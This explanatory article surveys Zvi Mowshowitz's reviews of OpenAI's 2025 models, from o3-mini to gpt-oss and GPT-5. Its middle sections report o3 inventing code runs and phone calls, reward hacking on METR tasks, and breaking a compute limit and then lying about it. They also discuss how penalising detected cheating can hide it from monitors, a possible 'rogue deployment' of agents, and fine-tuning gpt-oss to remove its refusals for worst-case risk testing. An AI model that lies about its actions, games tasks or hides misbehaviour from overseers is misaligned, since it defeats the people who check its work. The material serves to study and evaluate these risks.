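# Zvi Mowshowitz's Reviews of OpenAI's 2025 Models, from o3-mini to GPT-5.1

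## His review method and the early 2025 releases: o3-mini, Deep Research and GPT-4.5

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter about artificial intelligence. Through 2025 he reviewed each major model that OpenAI released, often within days. The reviews are long, chatty and full of other people's posts. He writes them partly to help readers get more "mundane utility", his term for the everyday value people get from AI, as distinct from its underlying capability. He also thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. In *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* (2025) he described Elon Musk's early plan for OpenAI, which was to build AI as generally capable as a person and then give it away, as "a recipe for human extinction". Because of this concern, he can spend pages on bioweapons tests when reviewing a cheap chatbot model, and he minds very much when a company publishes its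 safety results late.

### How he reviews a model

He usually starts with what the model does, who can use it, how many messages they get and what it costs. Then he reads the system card (he often calls it the "model card"), which a developer publishes with a model to report safety tests and some capability tests. Next he covers benchmarks, first the company's own and then outsiders'. After that he collects users' reactions, often sorted into favourable and unfavourable, and argues with them as he goes. He closed his o3-mini review with advice on which model to use for which job.

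In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, a later review, he called these collected reactions "representative opinion and feedback". "Representative" is a strong word, because the people he quotes mostly post about AI in public and include OpenAI staff, company founders and other newsletter writers. They probably know more and pay more than the typical ChatGPT user. He also chooses which reactions to include. In *On GPT-4.5* (2025), he acknowledged that informal impressions of a model come from small samples, are unsystematic and depend on trusting the person who reports them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that review was surprised that he had left out threads by the essayist Gwern, which the commenter thought contained some of the best examples of the model's strengths. On coding, Mowshowitz mostly passes on what programmers told him. The method works best when several people independently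 find the same fault, and worst on questions such as which model writes better prose.

Much of what Mowshowitz wrote in early 2025 depends on the difference between two kinds of language model. An ordinary chatbot model starts answering at once, while a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of thought, which the company often hides from the user. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mowshowitz grew warier of this technique as the year went on. He discussed how problems with RL had raised his assessment of the risk on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, after GPT-5's release.

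The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities call for extra safeguards before release. In early 2025 it covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was Medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was High or below. OpenAI later adopted a second version with three areas, first applying it in the system card for o3 and o4-mini.

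### o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model for mathematics, science and code, on 31 January 2025. It was the first reasoning model free ChatGPT users could try, according to OpenAI's launch page (2025). Plus and Team subscribers got 150 messages a day, three times the limit for its predecessor, o1-mini. The model could search the web but could not handle images, and OpenAI still recommended the larger o1 for broad general knowledge. Users also could not attach files, which Mowshowitz called a huge handicap.

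Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that ChatGPT's 150 daily o3-mini messages used the lowest of the model's three reasoning settings. They used medium, so readers who relied on him would have underrated the model they were getting. In his summary of OpenAI's results, o3-mini scored 60% on AIME, a mathematics competition, at low effort, 76.9% at medium and 87.3% at high, compared with 83.3% for o1.

Mowshowitz considered o3-mini mostly a faster and cheaper o1, with some advantages and some disadvantages. The outside evidence he found broadly fits that view. On WeirdML, an independent test of machine-learning code, only 8% of o3-mini's attempts failed to run, against 16% for o1 and 44% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. But o3-mini made poorer use of feedback, and o1 was well ahead after five rounds of it. Developers using the code editor Cursor still preferred Sonnet for most tasks. Mowshowitz also preferred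 it for conversation and anything else that needed neither the web nor heavy reasoning. He advised asking three or more models when the answer really mattered.

OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for model autonomy, which concerns a model's ability to acquire resources and help improve AI without people directing it. Mowshowitz wrote that autonomy was "Medium once again", but OpenAI's full system card for o3-mini (2025) identifies it as the first model to reach that level. The rating rested mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. With OpenAI's internal tools, o3-mini solved 61% of them, while o1 solved 48% without those tools. Without the tools, o3-mini solved only 39%, so much of the gain came from the tools rather than the model.

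Another test, on which o3-mini scored zero, asked models to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's own staff had made. Mowshowitz contrasted this with the model's 93% on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews and wondered whether the company needed a new interview. OpenAI explained that the model kept calling a tool that did not exist, even when testers repeatedly corrected it. The zero is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do once someone fixed that problem. Mowshowitz argued more convincingly that, because people build agents (systems that take actions over many steps) on top of models, testing the bare model may measure the wrong thing.

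He also pointed out a result that OpenAI passed over quickly. BBQ, a test for stereotyping, includes ambiguous questions where the right answer is that there is no way to know. On these, o3-mini was right 82% of the time, compared with 96% for o1. The bias worried him less than the underlying habit of going with a hunch and then reasoning from it. Deep Research later scored 63% on these questions, the same as o1-preview had the previous year, so the weakness did not start with o3-mini.

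Around the launch, OpenAI's leaders took questions on Reddit in the "ask me anything" session that the review's title refers to. Most questions were about when new features would arrive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also said he found a "fast takeoff", in which AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, more plausible than he had a couple of years before. When someone asked what OpenAI would do with human-level AI in 2030, Altman talked about speeding up scientific discovery. Mowshowitz thought the two answers did not fit together, because faster scientific progress is a very mild description of what a fast takeoff would bring.

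He was much angrier about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it. Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its weights closed. Mowshowitz thought this was a catastrophically bad answer. He holds that publishing the company's leading models would be existentially risky, harm national security and wreck the business, and that Altman knows it. He also objected to the phrase itself, because people who use it are urging others to side with whoever will hold power later, without showing that those in power will be right. But he thought it would probably do some good to release more of OpenAI's past models, which Kevin Weil, another executive there, said the company might do.

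### Deep Research

Two days after releasing o3-mini, OpenAI announced a research agent called Deep Research in *Introducing deep research* (2025). It searches the web to answer a user's question and returns a long report with sources. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it, with a limit of 100 queries a month. In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), Mowshowitz judged its work to be about as good as a graduate student intern's.

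Deep Research first asked the user to clarify the task and could then take up to 30 minutes, according to *Agents Go Deep* in deeplearning.ai's newsletter. It ran on an early version of o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model, which the company had not yet released on its own. It searched, opened pages, ran small programs to analyse data, and changed direction according to what it found. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, according to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Some tasks had a known right answer, others were open-ended with a scoring guide, and another model graded the results. Google's existing product of the same name gathered its sources first and then wrote. Mowshowitz thought that searching as the need arose was a huge upgrade.

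Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 very hard questions across many subjects, while o1 without tools had scored 9.1%. Mowshowitz called the jump quite big but noted that the comparison was unfair, because Deep Research had web access and programming tools and the other models had neither. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that the exam's makers had picked questions that the models of the day got wrong, which would make any later model look better than it was.

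Deep Research was useful for shopping, where a buyer can check the result and a few errors do little harm. Users also praised it for quick reviews of an unfamiliar literature and for time-consuming searches through regulations. Siqi Chen, who was paying a private team $150,000 to research treatments for his daughter's brain tumour, said the tool was already worth more to him than the team. Peter Wildeford, who runs a policy research institute, was less impressed. He found that it did an hour or two of first-pass desk research in about ten minutes but would not replace even a research assistant. Outside the newsletter, Timothy B. Lee showed the tool to specialists for *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), and an antitrust lawyer told him that they would use it in their own work.

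The complaints were more consistent than the praise. The reports were too long and buried the useful parts among unimportant ones. Mowshowitz had asked Google's version for a single number, the average age at which football kickers retire, and didn't get it. He thought OpenAI's version had the same fault. One user who tested it on a subfield he knew well judged about 90% of the report a coherent summary and 10% nonsense, and thought a non-expert could not have told which was which. Another user, who was in a lawsuit, had it write the other side's motion to dismiss. The weak arguments came from law firms' marketing pages and the strong ones from case text.

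OpenAI's own figures are better than this. On PersonQA, which asks for facts about people, Deep Research answered 86% correctly and hallucinated (stated something false as fact) 13% of the time, against 55% and 20% for o1. But PersonQA asks short questions with known answers, while the users were complaining about long reports, where the problem was often a bad source. Hallucination scores also don't measure omissions. Simon Willison, a programmer who liked the tool, pointed out in his note on the system card (2025) that readers can check the references for false claims but can't easily notice what the searches missed.

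Mowshowitz found Deep Research useful for people who knew how to use it, though he relied largely on other people's accounts because he had not yet paid for the Pro plan. He was skeptical of larger claims. When Noam Brown of OpenAI suggested that it might be the beginning of the end for Wikipedia, Mowshowitz replied that the two do different jobs, since Wikipedia is reliable, carefully edited and the same for everyone. Altman guessed that Deep Research could do a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks. Mowshowitz accepted 1%, with proper usage, but said he would have accepted the same figure for o1-pro or Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a little supporting software.

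His main complaint was that OpenAI had launched Deep Research without a system card, its standard safety document, two days after publishing one for the weaker o3-mini. He wrote to the company, which replied that it had tested the underlying model before launch, rated it Medium, and would publish a card when it opened the tool to Plus subscribers. As he understood OpenAI's position, a release to Pro users alone did not trigger its duty to disclose. He rejected this because anyone with $200 could get access, and he thought the launch went strongly against the spirit of the commitments that AI companies had made at the White House and in Seoul. He had some sympathy for a company under pressure from DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap reasoning model r1 had just made headlines, but he worried about how OpenAI would behave when the pressure and the stakes were higher.

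OpenAI published the card as promised on 25 February, the day Plus users got access and 23 days after the launch. Its contents make his complaint look stronger. Deep Research was the first model that OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity, and the company warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would mean a High rating. Customers had been using the tool for three weeks before outsiders could read this. The warning held up, as by July OpenAI was treating a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biological and chemical capability (Semafor, 2025).

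### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, relied on an older way of improving language models, which was to scale up pre-training. This is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI described the model as its largest yet, built with more computing power and more data at this stage. Unlike reasoning models, it wrote no chain of thought before answering. Altman warned that it would not crush benchmarks.

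GPT-4.5 was also extremely expensive. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $150 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o, the standard ChatGPT model, cost $2.50 and $10, as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). Mowshowitz told people to stop whining. If a person is going to read the answer, he argued, the price is close to nothing compared with the cost of getting the same help from a human. That is fair for someone typing questions into a chat window, but it doesn't help a developer whose program sends millions of requests, and Mowshowitz limited his argument to direct use.

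The clearest gain was in plain knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right, against 47% for o1, 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. On problems that reward working things out, OpenAI's figures are mixed:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
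| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed but mostly lost to a small reasoning model that cost far less to run. Mowshowitz also cited METR, an organisation that measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and one of Anthropic's Claude models on METR's tasks.

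He tentatively concluded that GPT-4.5 was a different sort of tool, neither a leap nor a flop. He thought it had better taste and more detailed knowledge and was good at a certain kind of writing, but was the wrong choice for code or hard reasoning. It was slightly useful when he asked it to help edit his review of it. The economist Tyler Cowen liked it more than almost anyone. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that bigger models will keep getting better, called the release "mostly a nothing burger" the day it came out, and the headline on Jeremy Kahn's report in Fortune (2025) was that its capabilities already lagged competitors'. Mowshowitz mocked Marcus for judging so early but partly agreed with him, conceding that performance outside matters of taste was clearly disappointing and ought to change people's expectations.

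The case for GPT-4.5's taste is the weak part of the review. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts and let people vote without knowing which model wrote which. Voters preferred the older model on four of the five. Mowshowitz took the test himself and preferred the older model on three, then asked Claude, whose choices seemed random. He called this a super disappointing result, and it is the closest the review comes to a controlled test. He blamed the public's taste and wondered about his own, but didn't change his verdict. Five short samples may be too few to show what people noticed in long conversations, but in that case his claim depends on the kind of impression he had warned about.

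He had little quarrel with the safety assessment and believed the ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, which were Low for cybersecurity and autonomy and Medium for the other two areas. But he was bothered by a sentence the philosopher Toby Ord had noticed, in which OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" even though it was the largest model the company had trained. Some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models, so the label could determine whether they covered GPT-4.5. OpenAI removed the sentence. Mowshowitz also wanted the company to say that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to adopt a rule that any model trained with more computing power than its predecessors would automatically be one.

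OpenAI had said at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and Mowshowitz wrote that losing it without a similar replacement would be a tragedy. Gwern's directory of GPT-4.5 links now includes an item titled "GPT-4.5 Removed from the ChatGPT Web Model Picker".

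## o3 and o4-mini: better use of tools, more false statements

OpenAI developed o3 through more reinforcement learning, rather than the additional pre-training that produced GPT-4.5. It first showed o3 in public on 20 December 2024, two months before it released GPT-4.5. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished math problems, o3 solved 25%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Its estimated rating in competitive programming would have put it around 175th among human coders. It also scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, and 87.5% when OpenAI spent more than $1,000 per task.

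In *o3, Oh My* (2024), Mowshowitz called the pace "scary fast". He thought o3 was almost certainly not AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas), though it might be at that level in coding. He correctly expected o3-mini to reach the public some time before the full model. He also thought o3 was relatively likely to be very unsafe by default. The jokes at the end of his post included a good forecast from Mikael Brockman, who predicted that o3 would produce complex solutions "that are incorrect in unprecedentedly confusing ways".

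OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, along with a smaller and cheaper model called o4-mini. The released o3 did worse on some of the December tests. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, reported that o3 scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Some of the gap may be due to how much computing power OpenAI used on each puzzle in December. On FrontierMath, o3 now scored slightly lower than o3-mini at its highest setting, and o4-mini scored almost twice as high as o3.

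### Why o3 became his main model

Mowshowitz liked o3 mainly for its use of tools. While reasoning, it could search the web, run Python code, read files and crop or rotate images, then use the results as it continued. OpenAI had trained it to decide when to use them. Willison had it work out where a photograph was taken and found the process "surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining" to watch.

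People could have got much of this from o1 by looking up a few relevant pages and pasting them into every question, but hardly anyone would bother. With o3, Mowshowitz stopped weighing whether a question was likely to fail and waste his time. By April he was paying for the $200 plan, which he had gone without in February. He was using o3 for most things and hardly wanted Deep Research.

Mowshowitz didn't think o3's underlying intelligence had improved much. The researcher known as Davidad called it the best system for combining thinking, coding and searching, but not the best at thinking alone, and other reports fit that description. The mathematician Daniel Litt gave it high-level problems and found it excellent when the right tool was available, but it disappointed him and hallucinated a lot when it had to reason without tools. Several programmers said it was superb at finding bugs but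 wrote ugly code. Mowshowitz recommended Google's Gemini 2.5 for very large files and for hard reasoning without tools, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for anything clearly within its ability. He had not been coding lately and had not used o4-mini, so his opinions on coding and o4-mini are second-hand.

He also used o3 to help write the review, more than he had used any earlier model for that purpose. Outside testers reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. To show what those scores meant, Mowshowitz compared them with figures o3 had supplied for how often junior and senior human professionals succeed. He labelled the figures as o3's but gave no sign of having checked them, an odd weakness in a review that warns that o3 often makes things up.

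### The evidence on honesty

OpenAI published the system card on launch day, which Mowshowitz appreciated after the delay with Deep Research. He was a bit nervous that OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework only two days before releasing models under it. He believed OpenAI had not changed the rules to let o3 through, but noted that he wouldn't know if it had. OpenAI rated both models below High in every category. The card's section on hallucinations alarmed him.

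OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gives these results on PersonQA and SimpleQA, the short factual tests the company had used for earlier models.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more right and wrong ones, but said the cause needed more research. Mowshowitz replied that making more claims was itself the fault.

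The table supports him, and it also shows that OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. If the percentages are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 answered about 63% of PersonQA and o3 about 92%. Compared with o1, o3's share of correct answers was 12 points higher and its share of false answers was 17 points higher. The answers o3 gave were also less reliable, with about 36% of them wrong, compared with about 25% of o1's.

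The research group Transluce found that o3 made false claims about its own actions, which are harder to excuse than a wrong answer about a stranger's birthplace. Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. People and AI agents held more than 1,000 conversations with it, and Transluce then used software to search the transcripts for surprising behaviour. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. In 352 instances, it invented detailed justifications for code it had never run.

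In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, a user asked for a random prime number. When the user questioned the answer, o3 said there was "overwhelming statistical evidence" that the number was prime. Pressed further, it claimed to have checked with a mathematics program and displayed the program's supposed output, including running times. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then said that it had generated a real prime but had lost it in a clipboard glitch and typed the number incorrectly. It said it could not provide the original because it had already closed the program.

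Transluce was looking for strange behaviour, and its version of o3 lacked tools that ChatGPT users had, so these counts don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But ordinary users found similar things. When Davidad asked where to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm details about a café. Wildeford caught it inventing clearly false facts three times in about ten hours of use. One of these, in an email it had drafted for him, described something he had never done.

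METR had three weeks to test o3 (OpenAI says 15 days, perhaps counting only working days). It estimated that o3 engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, in 1–2% of attempts. METR scored those attempts as failures. On a set of AI research tasks, it caught o3 cheating in 7 of 164 attempts. Counting the scores from those attempts would have put o3's total well above that of human experts. On a broader set, METR caught 8 cheating attempts out of more than 1,000. Counting those would have added only about five minutes to o3's time horizon, which METR put at around an hour and a half. Cheating would have raised the results much more on the research tasks because METR often counts only the best of several attempts there, and some of the scores have no upper limit.

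In June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) added evidence that o3 could recognise when it was cheating. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR still thought the behaviour was fairly benign in practice because it was easy to spot, and noted that o3 might be treating the tests as a kind of game.

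Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes broke a rule and then lied about it, for example after raising a limit on computing power against its instructions. But OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini both scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests of scheming, and Mowshowitz left that out.

He listed another favourable result, o3's first place on a leaderboard for honesty under pressure, but did not discuss its significance. The test comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether a model states its beliefs honestly when given a reason to lie, separately from whether those beliefs are accurate. o3 seems to have resisted pressure to lie better than its rivals but invented things when nobody had pushed it, so "dishonest" is too broad a word for its behaviour.

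### His argument about reward hacking

A few days after the review, Mowshowitz wrote in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (2025) that he still loved the model and used it for most of his queries, but had not realized how much it made up.

Mowshowitz started from Benjamin Todd's remark that language models were aligned by default but agents trained with reinforcement learning cheat by default, which he thought was roughly right. Companies had trained earlier chatbots largely on people's judgements of their answers, so the chatbots behaved approximately as people wanted. They also weren't capable enough to find most ways of cheating. A reasoning model rewarded for completing tasks is more capable, and if exploiting a loophole raises its score, training reinforces that behavior.

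The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked whether training in many different environments would help with reward hacking, since a model could not then rely on one environment's flaws. Mowshowitz doubted it, because finding and using flaws is a general skill. He concluded that reward hacking can be reduced but not really solved.

Mowshowitz thinks the most obvious fix, catching the cheating and penalising it, could make matters worse in the long run. If developers penalise only the cheating they detect, training favours cheating they can't detect. A model may also learn to behave well in training but not in real use. Developers would then see fewer problems and feel safer as their models became more capable and better at hiding what they do.

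He calls the worst version of this mistake "the Most Forbidden Technique". The LessWrong post *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes him as saying that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on whatever they use to inspect that method. Reading a model's chain of thought is one of the best ways to discover that it plans to deceive someone. If training punishes the model for writing down such plans, it may stop writing them down but still deceive people.

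This is why Mowshowitz found o3's absurd lies partly reassuring. No model can make several phone calls in eight seconds, and o3 did little to make its lies plausible. When one user complained that o3's reasoning had included a plan to fabricate an answer to satisfy the user, another user, Gary Basin, asked whether they would rather o3 hid the plan. Mowshowitz took such cases as a sign that OpenAI was not punishing o3 for revealing its plans. He also saw them as a warning about later models that came while the lies were still easy to catch.

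He also wrote that o3 didn't seem to lie to him. He credited his custom instructions, ChatGPT's memory of his earlier conversations, and the millions of words of his own writing that had probably gone into its training. He considered himself very good at spotting invented facts. He then added that right after he hit send, o3 had answered a question about summer camps by "just making stuff up like everyone else reports". He wrote that perhaps he had been asking the right questions until then. His correction is a good reason to discount anyone's impression that a model is honest with them in particular.

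### Other explanations for the false statements

Transluce suggested a simpler cause, which is that training may reward only correct final answers. A blind guess then has some chance of earning a reward, while an admission of ignorance has none. Pretending to run code might also help a model work through some problems, and the habit could then carry over to conversations where it misleads people. Mowshowitz quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who blamed weak checking during training. A grader that can't verify every detail will sometimes reward an answer that contains invented details.

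*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, made a broader version of the first argument. It argued that some false statements begin in pre-training, because nothing in the text lets a model work out an arbitrary fact it has rarely seen. The errors persist because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. The paper proposed penalising confident errors more than admissions of ignorance.

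The SimpleQA figures fit this explanation well. Right and wrong answers add up to 100% for o3 and 99% for o4-mini, so the new models almost never declined to answer, while o1 declined about 9% of the time. The paper explains less about the prime number case, where o3 kept adding to a story about its own actions after the user challenged it.

All of these explanations are compatible with Mowshowitz's view that reinforcement learning causes the problem, but they suggest different remedies. If o3 guesses because the scoring rewards guessing, OpenAI can give credit for admitting ignorance instead, and the model then has less reason to hide what it doesn't know. Mowshowitz's argument about concealment is much stronger for deliberate cheating than for invented birthplaces, but he tends to treat the two as one problem.

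Hasan Can, a frequent commenter on new models, speculated that OpenAI had rushed o3's release in response to Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's short testing period makes that plausible. A rush could explain why OpenAI shipped the model with these faults, but not where the faults came from, since Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini also claimed to use tools they didn't have.

### Whether commercial pressure will fix it

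David Zechowy gave the most hopeful reply in the discussion Mowshowitz quoted, arguing that reward hacking makes models less useful, so companies have a reason to fix it, and that what they learn could help prevent more dangerous kinds. Mowshowitz agreed about the incentive and thought it so strong that companies were underinvesting in alignment even on purely commercial grounds. But customers mainly punish failures they notice, so a patch that hid the problem would satisfy them too. He also pointed out that the incentive already existed and had not worked. METR made a similar point in June, after seeing such behaviour in models from several developers.

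Some later evidence favours Zechowy. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, compared five models in four scenarios. o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test was small and another model judged the results, but it suggests that newer models need not be worse. OpenAI also reported lower rates of deception for GPT-5 in August 2025.

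But Mowshowitz's theory predicts much the same thing. Visible cheating should fall whether companies solve the problem or their models learn to hide the cheating. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence other than how often they catch a model cheating.

Some experimental evidence supports his worry. METR cited OpenAI research in which training a model not to exploit a task sometimes led it to cheat in ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. METR warned that simple fixes could hide reward hacking without eliminating it, and said it would want to check more carefully if the blatant kind disappeared. But it also asked for more experiments, and the research it cited involved strong training pressure against a monitor, so it doesn't show that every attempt to discourage cheating makes the cheating harder to detect.

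Evidence about o3 suggests that its reasoning stayed fairly easy to inspect. In a trial with OpenAI, METR used software to search the chains of thought from 2,752 of METR's past queries for signs of cheating, and a manual check confirmed that the flagged chains did discuss cheating. In April 2026 OpenAI added a section to o3's system card comparing how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. On the tests with results for both models, the monitor did at least as well with o3 as with o1. When told to control what its reasoning looked like, o3 rarely succeeded, and its success rate approached 1% for long chains of thought. METR's progress report for June to August 2025 also described tests with clues that models could use only by reasoning about them in writing. In those tests, the written reasoning almost always revealed the clue.

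These results support Mowshowitz's view that chains of thought are worth protecting. He had praised the major labs for keeping them out of training, but *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* now carries an update suggesting that developers had accidentally used chains of thought in training some of the models in its experiments.

More than a year after o3's release, commercial pressure had not resolved the issue. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to its progress report for March to June 2026, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing.

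Developers can also discourage cheating without punishing a model each time they catch it. METR suggested using a monitor to find the flaw in a test and then fixing the test, so that the trick stops working whether or not the model hides it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. Mowshowitz would probably call both methods only mitigations, and he would be right, because a repaired test may have other flaws and a model might confess only some of what it did.

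## gpt-oss and GPT-5: quality, honesty and the pace of progress

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone could download, run and alter. Six months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open weights. The models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, or weights. The larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller needs 16 GB. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI claimed that the larger model came close to o4-mini on the main reasoning benchmarks.

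### Doubts about gpt-oss

Mowshowitz spent several days collecting reactions to gpt-oss, and by then GPT-5 was out, so he called his review *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He thought the gpt-oss models were clearly good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had targeted, but he didn't expect them to find much use, because people who wanted a cheap model could use Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5. He wasn't sure that even people who needed an open model for security or customisation would choose gpt-oss.

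The most common complaint was that the models had very little factual knowledge. One user pointed out that gpt-oss-20b scored only 6.7% on SimpleQA, while models of similar size from Google and Mistral scored 10 to 12%. A reader who had tried both models replied to Mowshowitz that they seemed to have just the narrow skills needed to match o4-mini on the usual benchmarks and to be far behind on almost everything else. For example, when the reader asked gpt-oss-120b who Zvi Mowshowitz was, the answer described a board-game reviewer with a Texas doctorate and a published game called Möb. The answer from Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right in outline, and only the details were made up.

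Some of the bad reports may reflect faulty set-ups. On WeirdML, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% through one choice of hosting companies and 40.2% through another.

Mowshowitz still called the release a huge mistake, mainly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. He expected Chinese labs to learn OpenAI's methods this way and narrow the gap with American companies. The same reader doubted it, since Qwen already had an open model that did about as well on the benchmarks where gpt-oss looked good and didn't share its weaknesses elsewhere. The reader had the stronger argument, because a lab gains little by copying a model that is no better than its own. The reader also found glaring errors in the AI-written analyses that Mowshowitz had included. In one, o3-pro gave a 55% chance that Chinese labs would match GPT-4 by the end of 2026, which they had already done in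 2024.

### Attacking the model before releasing it

Mowshowitz thought much better of the safety testing. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer ban abusive users or fix a weakness, and anyone with the skill can train away the model's refusals. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss-120b before release by trying to make it as dangerous as it could.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing power, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They fine-tuned (further trained) gpt-oss-120b, first rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material,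 including laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges.

OpenAI concluded that the altered model still fell short of High, the rating that calls for extra safeguards. The model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led by one point on that test. It did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and METR also gave input on the risk assessment, according to its *November 2025 progress report*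 (2025).

Mowshowitz thought these were the right two questions but wasn't convinced by the second answer, because one chart seemed to him to show a potentially substantial jump. The paper partly supports him. The fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open model in the comparison. Even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin on TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. But Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so the true gap was probably smaller.

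He also warned that if the rule lets each company release a model slightly more dangerous than the ones already available, the limit rises with every release. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made people safer on balance. He still saw about a 25% chance that OpenAI's framework would, in hindsight, have called for a High rating.

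OpenAI did not repeat the exercise on GPT-5, a much stronger model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that OpenAI had the data to do so and chose not to. OpenAI did test a version of GPT-5-Thinking without the usual refusals but, by Adler's account, did not train one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. Mowshowitz understood why OpenAI stopped there, but he still wanted it to run that test, at the very least before letting customers fine-tune the model.

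OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as High capability in biology as a precaution, but acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The missing test therefore didn't reduce the safeguards OpenAI had to apply, though it left everyone less sure how much dangerous capability those safeguards had to contain.

### GPT-5 as several models

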